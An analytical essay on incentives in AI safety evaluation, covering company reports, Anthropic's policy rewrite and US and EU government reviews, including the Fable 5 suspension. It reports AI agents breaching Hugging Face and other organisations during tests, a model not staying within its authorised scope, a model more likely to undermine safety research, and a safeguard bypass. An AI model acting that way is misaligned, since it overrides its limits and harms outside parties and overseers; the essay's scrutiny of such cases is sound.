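A company finds it harder to stay silent about an incident when an outsider knows that something has happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

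Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's. The publicity may have led Anthropic to search its old records, or to publish something it already knew. The dates alone don't show which, and the difference matters because a company could not have disclosed a breach it hadn't noticed. Either way, the public learned of the earliest incidents at least about three months after they occurred.

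### Vague pass marks and reassuring conclusions

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies' 2025 reports mostly failed to explain what their published results meant. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests it reported, and scored so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was nearing its ceiling. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put o3 below the danger threshold, or what results would have put it above.

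He found similar gaps in what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their models. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold, and it mostly didn't say which tests led to these conclusions. It had earlier written that one biology benchmark was no longer hard enough to rule out danger, but it didn't repeat this warning in its next report. OpenAI said that its models couldn't do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous, although its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them.

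The companies may still have been right. Someone who answers exam questions about viruses well can't necessarily work with viruses in a laboratory, and the same may be true of a model. One reader defended very high pass marks on these grounds, replying to Stein-Perlman that current tests don't measure long-term memory or the ability to learn on the job. But a company that holds this view could say in advance what score or experiment would change its mind, because otherwise it can explain away every high score.

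A clear safety limit doesn't help much if the company also decides which models it applies to. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule didn't apply because it had designed the model for programming. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which is too close to the limit to inspire much confidence. The model may have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on it until it passed.

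### What three safety reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between April and June 2025. They used STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger that they had all helped to write. It has 28 criteria, but their summary counts 23 because some are alternatives. For example, a test with human graders needs different details from one with automatic grading.

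For most of the tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered the teams' objections before finalising the scores.

| Report | Test | Applicable criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
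| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company had partly or fully met the requirement somewhere in its report, so each company could improve by copying the others. No company met the other seven. None gave an example question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks a capability or because the test failed to bring it out.

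Some omissions made results look less worrying. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison understates their ability on it.

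OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. In a harder format, which asks for every correct answer, the test's makers later measured 35% for o1 and 44% for o3. This does not appear to be concealment, because the makers published their recommended format only after OpenAI's report, and the easier format gave o3 a higher score than the harder one did. But the matching scores would have led readers to conclude wrongly that the danger was not growing.

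The study covers only three reports, one kind of danger and one kind of test. The standard didn't exist when the companies wrote their reports, so they couldn't have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers probably did worse. Publishing some details could help attackers or competitors, although a company could show them to an independent reviewer instead. The count also gives every criterion equal weight, but a reader worried about elicitation would care more about some than others.

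Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, but a mid-2026 review suggests that greater length hasn't solved the problem. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that document with four earlier Anthropic system cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results, because those results depended on Anthropic's internal software or on settings the public can't use.

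The reviewers' sharpest criticism is that Anthropic played down two unfavourable findings about Mythos 5. UK AISI had found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its inputs. Anthropic published both findings, but placed them beneath a reassuring headline, which the reviewers call the clearest sign that its presentation was more favourable than the evidence justified. They also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

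Simula's reviewers examined documents and didn't test the models, so they can show that Anthropic played down a result but not how dangerous the model is. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about contamination and how its models compare with others. Companies have an incentive to leave out bad results, because publishing them gives critics something to quote and omitting them may attract less criticism.

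### Rewriting the threshold

A company can also change the policy that makes a result count as unfavourable. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to put specified safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause development if it couldn't do so. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

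*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares the old and new versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future ones, such as protection against theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can automate AI research, the old policy had a lower threshold, for a model that could fully replace a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, and a higher one, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had promised to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that promise and keeps only the higher threshold, which it defines as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

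Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: the political climate had turned against regulation, a single company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, and Anthropic's test results were in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are already available by the time such trials end.

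Anthropic says that no test yet exists that would justify a firm pass mark, which partly answers the complaint about vague ones. The lack of such a test also reveals a weakness in any policy that acts only on proof of danger, because when tests are inconclusive, the outcome depends on the company's default. In May 2025, Anthropic defaulted to caution and applied stronger safeguards to some models because it could no longer make a good case that they were safe.

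Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The coming thresholds seemed to him to demand protection against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Gallagher quotes him as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Few insiders have said so plainly that a safety policy gave a company's evaluators a reason to find less danger. Karnofsky was defending a change he wanted, so he had reason to stress the old policy's faults. He also says he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His account is good evidence that the incentive existed, but much weaker evidence that it changed a result.

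Critics have focused on the broken expectation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment and inviting people to hold the company to it. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. An escape clause had also allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise that nobody will follow, but they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

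Anthropic offered more reporting, and now publishes an overall risk assessment every three to six months. Williams and Freund welcome this but point out that Anthropic still judges its own progress, and that the policy required outside review only for extremely capable models and heavily redacted reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions of the policy by 8 July.

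The rewritten policy probably makes it easier for Anthropic's staff to report that a model has crossed a threshold, because the consequences are milder and evaluators are less tempted to deny the danger. But such a report now offers the public less protection, because the company can admit the danger and carry on.

### When companies announce danger themselves

OpenAI's recent decisions are the best evidence that companies don't always hide bad safety results. In August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking risk in its safety policy. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating. In August, OpenAI had treated its doubt as a reason for caution, whereas in 2025 it had called o3 "on the cusp" of a higher risk level and kept it at the lower one.

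The rating didn't stop OpenAI from offering Astra to selected customers two days later, with its full hacking abilities restricted to a small group of testers. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Shelving a finished product meant giving up sales, so OpenAI presumably believed the result. Both decisions came soon after the Hugging Face attack, when another accident would have been especially damaging. They show that a company will sometimes act on its own unfavourable findings, but not that it would do so without outside scrutiny.

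Some critics think announcements of danger are a form of advertising, since a model that can break into computers must also be impressive. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic made claims about an unreleased model to attract attention before selling shares to the public. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports similar suspicions about tests in which models deceive or blackmail people. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI czar, called the methodology flawed and "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind said most papers on the subject interpret "cherry-picked results". Krier works for a competitor of Anthropic, but his objection is about method, and readers can check it against the papers.

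Announcing danger can also serve a company's political aims. Anthropic says it had hoped to use evidence of dangerous abilities to persuade governments and other companies to act. Any resulting rules might make the world safer, and they might also be harder on smaller rivals than on Anthropic. Neither a safety motive nor a commercial one makes a finding false. In their 2025 reports, companies tended to draw reassuring conclusions from results that matched or beat those of human experts. The critics' case would be stronger if companies had regularly exaggerated danger in their formal safety ratings, where a high rating brings burdensome duties.

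A company may gain most when its model appears to fall just short of the threshold, because it can then impress investors without having to add safeguards. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats, which signalled to investors that the technology was powerful but didn't trigger the safeguards for the next level. The statement may have been accurate, but outsiders couldn't check it without a published pass mark.

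## Why government evaluators may exceed their remit

A company usually gains from a reassuring result when it tests its own model, but a government official who tests the same model has less to gain. If the model later causes harm, people will ask who let it through, while hardly anyone will miss a useful model that was never released. This can lead a government evaluator to go beyond its mandate or its evidence.

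Pressures other than blame can also push government evaluators beyond their remit. Some economists argue that agencies seek larger missions for the money and standing they bring. An agency can also gain control over which models reach the market without seeking it, if others start to treat its test as a condition of release. Events in the United States since June 2026 provide some evidence on each explanation.

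### Unequal blame

Suppose an official must either clear a model for release or flag it as too dangerous, and believes it would cause serious harm with probability p. Flagging a harmless model is a false alarm, with loss F, and clearing a harmful one is a miss, with loss M.

Flagging the model is a mistake only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Clearing it is a mistake only if the model is harmful, so its expected cost is p × M. The official should therefore flag the model when

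p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the rule is to flag the model when

p > F / (F + M)

If approving a harmful model hurts the public four times as much as blocking a safe one, an official should block any model whose chance of causing harm is above 1/5, or 20%. But the official doesn't bear the public's losses. A disaster would bring hearings and perhaps end the official's career, while the people who would have benefited from a blocked model may never learn that it existed. If the official therefore treats approving a harmful model as 19 times as bad as blocking a safe one, the cut-off falls to 1/20, or 5%. The official then wrongly blocks every model whose chance of causing harm is between 5% and 20%.

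If an official clears 100 models that each have a 10% chance of causing harm, about ten will cause harm, a loss to the public of, say, 40 units. Blocking them all deprives the public of about 90 harmless models, a loss of 90. The public would be better off if the official cleared them all, but the official feels the ten misses as a loss of 190 and so blocks them all.

Under this rule, cautious officials may often be right. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right cut-off is 1%, and an official who uses 5% is too lenient. Much of the disagreement over AI regulation is about the size of M, the harm from a miss, which nobody knows. To show overreach, a critic would have to show that officials weigh the two harms differently from the public, not just that they flag many models.

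Officials can also face the opposite pressure in a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly. If an official weighs a false alarm and a miss equally, at 4 each, the cut-off rises to 50%. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order on AI testing because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press.

### Evidence from drug approval

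The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same choice with new medicines for decades. In 1974, its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

After a 1962 US law required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) later found that drug research had also become much less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser. The American decline was steeper, so the law probably explains part of it but not all.

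Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how strict the FDA should be if it weighed the harm of approving ineffective drugs against the harm of rejecting effective ones for each disease. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance that a trial passes a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, they put the best figure at about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient. If fear of blame explained the standard, it should have been too strict for both diseases. A fixed convention that ignores differences between diseases explains the pattern better.

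The imbalance also shrank once patients could see how delay was harming them. In 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new drugs, and the agency began to approve some of them on earlier evidence. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews, and the FDA works to deadlines. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that between 2001 and 2010 the FDA typically finished its first review of a new drug in 303 days, compared with 366 in the European Union.

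Faster reviews may have led the FDA to miss more safety problems. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. The agency's caution seems to depend on who complains most effectively, as well as on a constant fear of approving something harmful.

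AI developers know when an agency is holding up their model, and they can afford lobbyists. The model's future users can't complain about a product they have never heard of. An official reviewing an unreleased model will therefore feel some pressure to avoid a false alarm, but mostly because of the harm to the developer.

### Larger missions and larger budgets

William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to maximise their agency's budget. A larger budget brings them more staff, influence and prestige. The legislature can't easily stop them because only the agency knows what its work really costs.

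Suppose an agency's first test of an AI model in a year is worth $10 million to the public, the second $9 million, and so on down to $1 million for the tenth. Each test costs $5.5 million. The agency should stop after five tests, because the sixth is worth only $5 million. But all ten are worth $55 million, which is also what they cost, so an agency that can offer the legislature ten tests or none can get funding for ten. In Niskanen's simplest model, the agency also produces twice as much as it should.

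Niskanen's critics questioned almost every step of his argument. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger (1974) argued that officials care about the money left over after necessary costs, because they can spend it as they like. Niskanen later accepted much of this. Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983) pointed out that legislators can demand information and refuse a bad offer. Patrick Dunleavy (1991) argued that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office to a large one that does routine work. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap (1989) found only a weak link between the growth of US agencies and their employees' pay, so officials may gain less from expansion than Niskanen assumed.

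The evidence from AI testing is also mixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, is asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). But BIS hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. An office trying to expand would probably have used the powers it already had. Trade talks with China are a simpler explanation for the gap.

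The main federal order on AI testing didn't provide new money either, so agencies must carry it out with existing funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Any officials who wanted the work for a larger budget didn't get one from the order.

### When others act on a measurement

An evaluator with no power to restrict a product can still limit who buys it if regulators base their rules on its evaluations. Credit-rating agencies began as private firms that sold opinions about whether borrowers would repay their debts. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission started using the ratings of approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Other regulators followed, and some institutions could no longer buy the debt of borrowers with poor ratings, even if they disagreed with the ratings.

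The same could happen to an AI test, even if the evaluator never changes its methods. Suppose an agency flags a model only so that experts will examine it more closely. A false alarm then wastes a few days of testing, which might count as a loss of 0.1 instead of 1. If a miss still counts as a loss of 4, the right cut-off is 0.1/4.1, or about 2.4%. If another office then starts blocking every model the agency flags, the loss from a false alarm rises to 1, so the cut-off should rise to 20%. If it stays at 2.4%, which was sensible for screening, the office will block many harmless models.

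The agency's staff may think they stayed within their remit in such a case, and they may be right. The fault lies with whoever turned the measurement into a condition without asking whether its cut-off suited the new purpose.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) its testing role. The NSA's director uses the classified hacking benchmark to designate "covered frontier models", but must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Developers and researchers will learn of it only "as appropriate".

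Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, the review of up to 30 days comes before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

Several features of the order are evidence against an agency power grab. The review is voluntary, and under the White House text, this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence. The government considered a 90-day review period before settling on 30 days, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The Congressional Research Service worries instead that the review will miss dangers if large developers decline to take part, the definition covers too few models, or 30 days is too short.

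The choice of the NSA as evaluator is more worrying, because the agency not only protects US government systems but also breaks into foreign ones to collect intelligence, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants early access to powerful models has a reason to prefer a low threshold, because more models will then qualify for review. No public evidence shows that the NSA has set the threshold for this reason, but the threshold is classified, so outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

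A company that disagrees with its designation has no clear remedy. Like most executive orders, the White House order creates no rights enforceable in court. That matters little while the review is voluntary, but would matter a great deal if the designation became a condition of release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group working on cybersecurity defence. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

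Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before Congress in July. So the government clearly caused the suspension, although Anthropic chose to comply by shutting off American users too.

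#### The evidence behind the order

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and builds its own models. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

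Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, and Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5. If this is right, taking Fable 5 away from foreigners did little to keep them from getting the abilities described in the report.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and it chose the comparison itself. But its claim is specific enough for someone with the Amazon report to check. The government has said much less. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials provided only verbal evidence. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When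 members of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISSI, the department's model-testing centre, then called CAISI.

His answer doesn't show that the centre had examined the Amazon report before the letter went out. Anthropic says the centre's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The centre had stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of its view. If that account is accurate, the officials who restricted the model went further than their evaluators' findings supported, and the evaluators may not have overreached.

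#### How the error-cost rule applies

A short pause is much less disruptive than a permanent ban, so it can be justified at a lower probability of harm. Officials who hear that someone has bypassed the safeguards of a powerful hacking model may reasonably pause the model before investigating. This argument is strong for the first few days but weakens as the pause continues, particularly because Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws.

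Unequal blame fits this case fairly well. After a warning from a company as prominent as Amazon, any later attack would look like the fault of the official who received it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny this but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible motive, and critics point to the administration's earlier disputes with the company. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the decision came from fear of blame or from hostility.

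The false alarm, if it was one, was unusually visible because the model was already in use. Customers knew what they had lost, and Anthropic could describe the harm in public. A 30-day review before release would produce no such outcry, so officials could extend an unnecessary delay with less political risk.

Some of the harm continued after Commerce lifted the controls. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had little reason to risk another shutdown by allowing borderline requests, so the official's fear of missing a danger made the product more restrictive.

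#### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Those departments did not review this letter, so Commerce could act quickly, but nobody outside it had to agree that the evidence was good enough.

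Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals. Commerce also didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

The essay's main question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. BIS previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain", and Bloomberg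 Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, so challengers must argue that the department had no power to act at all or violated the Constitution.

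### Whether the review is voluntary in practice

The order's promise not to create a licence applies only to its own section on frontier models and doesn't limit what BIS can do under export law. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the order's process. This is the strongest evidence that the review is not fully voluntary, because it comes from the official who would use those tools.

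A threat like this can work even if officials rarely carry it out. Suppose a 30-day review costs a company 30 units and a forced shutdown after launch costs it 300, because customers move to competitors. The company is better off volunteering for the review if that lowers its chance of a shutdown by more than ten percentage points. The Fable 5 case made such a shutdown easier to imagine.

Michelle De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, similarly suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the process depends on government pressure and on companies' judgement that resisting would harm them more than complying. According to the law-firm analysis on Mondaq, participation will probably be close to compulsory, because a company that refuses may face security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

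Companies' behaviour since June is consistent with this. OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Giving approval is the role of a licensing authority, which the order had disclaimed only four weeks earlier.

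When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing and a large amount of computing power. The timing makes it hard to regard these promises as entirely voluntary, though Anthropic might have offered some of this anyway. It had been giving federal testers access for nearly two years and says it favours a law that lets the government block unsafe releases.

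Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That cooperation didn't prevent the shutdown, so a company may doubt that the formal review would protect it either. There is no public case yet of the government punishing a developer for refusing to take part.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time but wouldn't release it. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that officials would show the framework only to selected companies, several of which attended a meeting in Washington the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

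Showing a secret review framework only to some developers gives large companies an advantage, since they can prepare for rules that smaller competitors have never seen. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that groups on both the left and the right wanted the framework published.

#### What the lawsuit revealed

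Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of executive power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on. The group argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim goes beyond the group's evidence, but the administration has made it hard to test.

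The government first responded to the request with 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The parties then agreed to narrow the request. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

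The government had to list what it was withholding, and the list is more informative than the blacked-out pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes three kinds of record.

| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 pages | 31 July |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

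The messages show that officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The order allows the government to help choose partners, so this doesn't show that anyone exceeded the mandate. The names came from customer lists that the companies had submitted, and the list doesn't show whether the government removed any. If it accepted them all, it did little more than keep a register, but if it removed some, it was deciding who could buy an American company's product.

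The draft order is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority. A voluntary scheme needs little authority, since companies can show their models to whomever they like, but a compulsory one would need a law authorizing it.

#### The case for secrecy

The government told Protect Democracy that releasing the withheld material could gravely damage national security. It also cited a cybersecurity law, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists and the privacy of advice to the president. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House argued the tests themselves may contain classified information.

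Some of these reasons for secrecy are good. Foreign governments could learn from a published hacking benchmark which kinds of attack American officials fear most, and developers could train their models on it. A company that knew the exact threshold might weaken its model's performance on the test to score just below it. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to find powerful models that the public can't yet use.

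The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. Axios points out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In August, an official defended withholding the framework by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". By October, the government was claiming a national-security exemption for it. Parts of the framework may be classified, or officials may have classified it later, but the August remark suggests that they would have preferred to keep it private anyway.

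De Mooy proposes a compromise based on older export controls, under which the government published the encryption strength or computer speed that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods secret. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can look up a chip's speed but needs a test to measure a model's hacking ability. Even so, the government could publish the time limits, the name of the official who decides and the procedure for disputing a decision without revealing test questions or helping an attacker. A company would need this information to show that an evaluator had exceeded its remit.

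### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its formal powers are greater than those in the American order. The Commission can demand access to a model for testing, and it can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

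The Act lets the Commission test a model if the company's documents don't settle whether the company is following the rules, or to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, particularly after a warning from an independent scientific panel. A demand for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel or change it.

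The main threshold in the EU AI Act is public. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and a developer can work out its model's total before training starts. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and can ask for a new assessment six months after the Commission designates the model.

| | American review and export controls | EU AI Act |
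|---|---|---|
| Basis for access to the model | Voluntary agreement | Legal duty, with fines |
| Threshold for closer review | Classified | Mostly public |
| Grounds for restriction | Not stated in detail to Anthropic | Set out in law |
| Challenge in court | Narrow and uncertain | Available under EU law |

These limits don't remove the incentive to be overcautious, because a Commission official will also get more blame for a disaster than for a delay. The Act's wording also leaves room for judgement. It requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission orders a company to reduce a systemic risk, but allows a withdrawal wherever one is "necessary and appropriate". An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so a model could stay off the market for months before a court rules. The advantage over the American arrangement is that the Commission must give reasons,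 and a judge can review them.

### Documented and predicted overreach

The Fable 5 order is the only documented American restriction here that comes close to overreach. Commerce applied a rule about certain countries' military-intelligence users to every foreign national, and the only published comparison suggests that the reported ability was already widely available. The case is not conclusive, because that comparison comes from the company that Commerce restricted and no court has ruled on the order. Commerce also backed down within three weeks, first letting approved organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June, as Tech Policy Press reported.

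The claim that the NSA's classified threshold will become a de facto licence is still a prediction. Kessler's warning and OpenAI's restricted launch make that outcome more likely, but the administration has since moved towards lighter oversight. In September, it signed an accord with six technology companies that relies on internal controls and external auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this accord with the June order. Reuters reported that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December on target dates for carrying it out, including a 31 January 2027 date for minimum standards for internal controls. Officials who wanted to control every release would have had little reason to give the companies so much of the work.

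There is even less direct evidence for the fear that officials will trade approval for political favours. It would support this fear if the government refused to clear a partner and had no security reason, or if it imposed export controls on a developer that had declined the review but posed no greater danger than its competitors. The 28 withheld messages might show whether the government has refused to clear anyone.

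## How national policy shapes what governments test

The Fable 5 dispute was between a government and one of its own companies. Officials who test a foreign competitor's model face a different temptation, because a poor result can serve trade and foreign policy as well as safety. The clearest example is the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose R1 model became popular worldwide in January 2025. CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, published its results on 30 September 2025.

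### Who ordered the DeepSeek evaluation

Some American politicians had already made up their minds about DeepSeek by April 2025, when a House committee on competition with China called it a "digital enforcer of the CCP" (Chinese Communist Party), according to Taipei Times (2025). In his AI Action Plan that July, President Trump told the Commerce Department to have CAISI study leading Chinese models and publish evaluations of how closely they matched the party's talking points. The plan therefore specified both the country to test and one of the faults to look for. It included no similar instruction to check American models for the American government's talking points.

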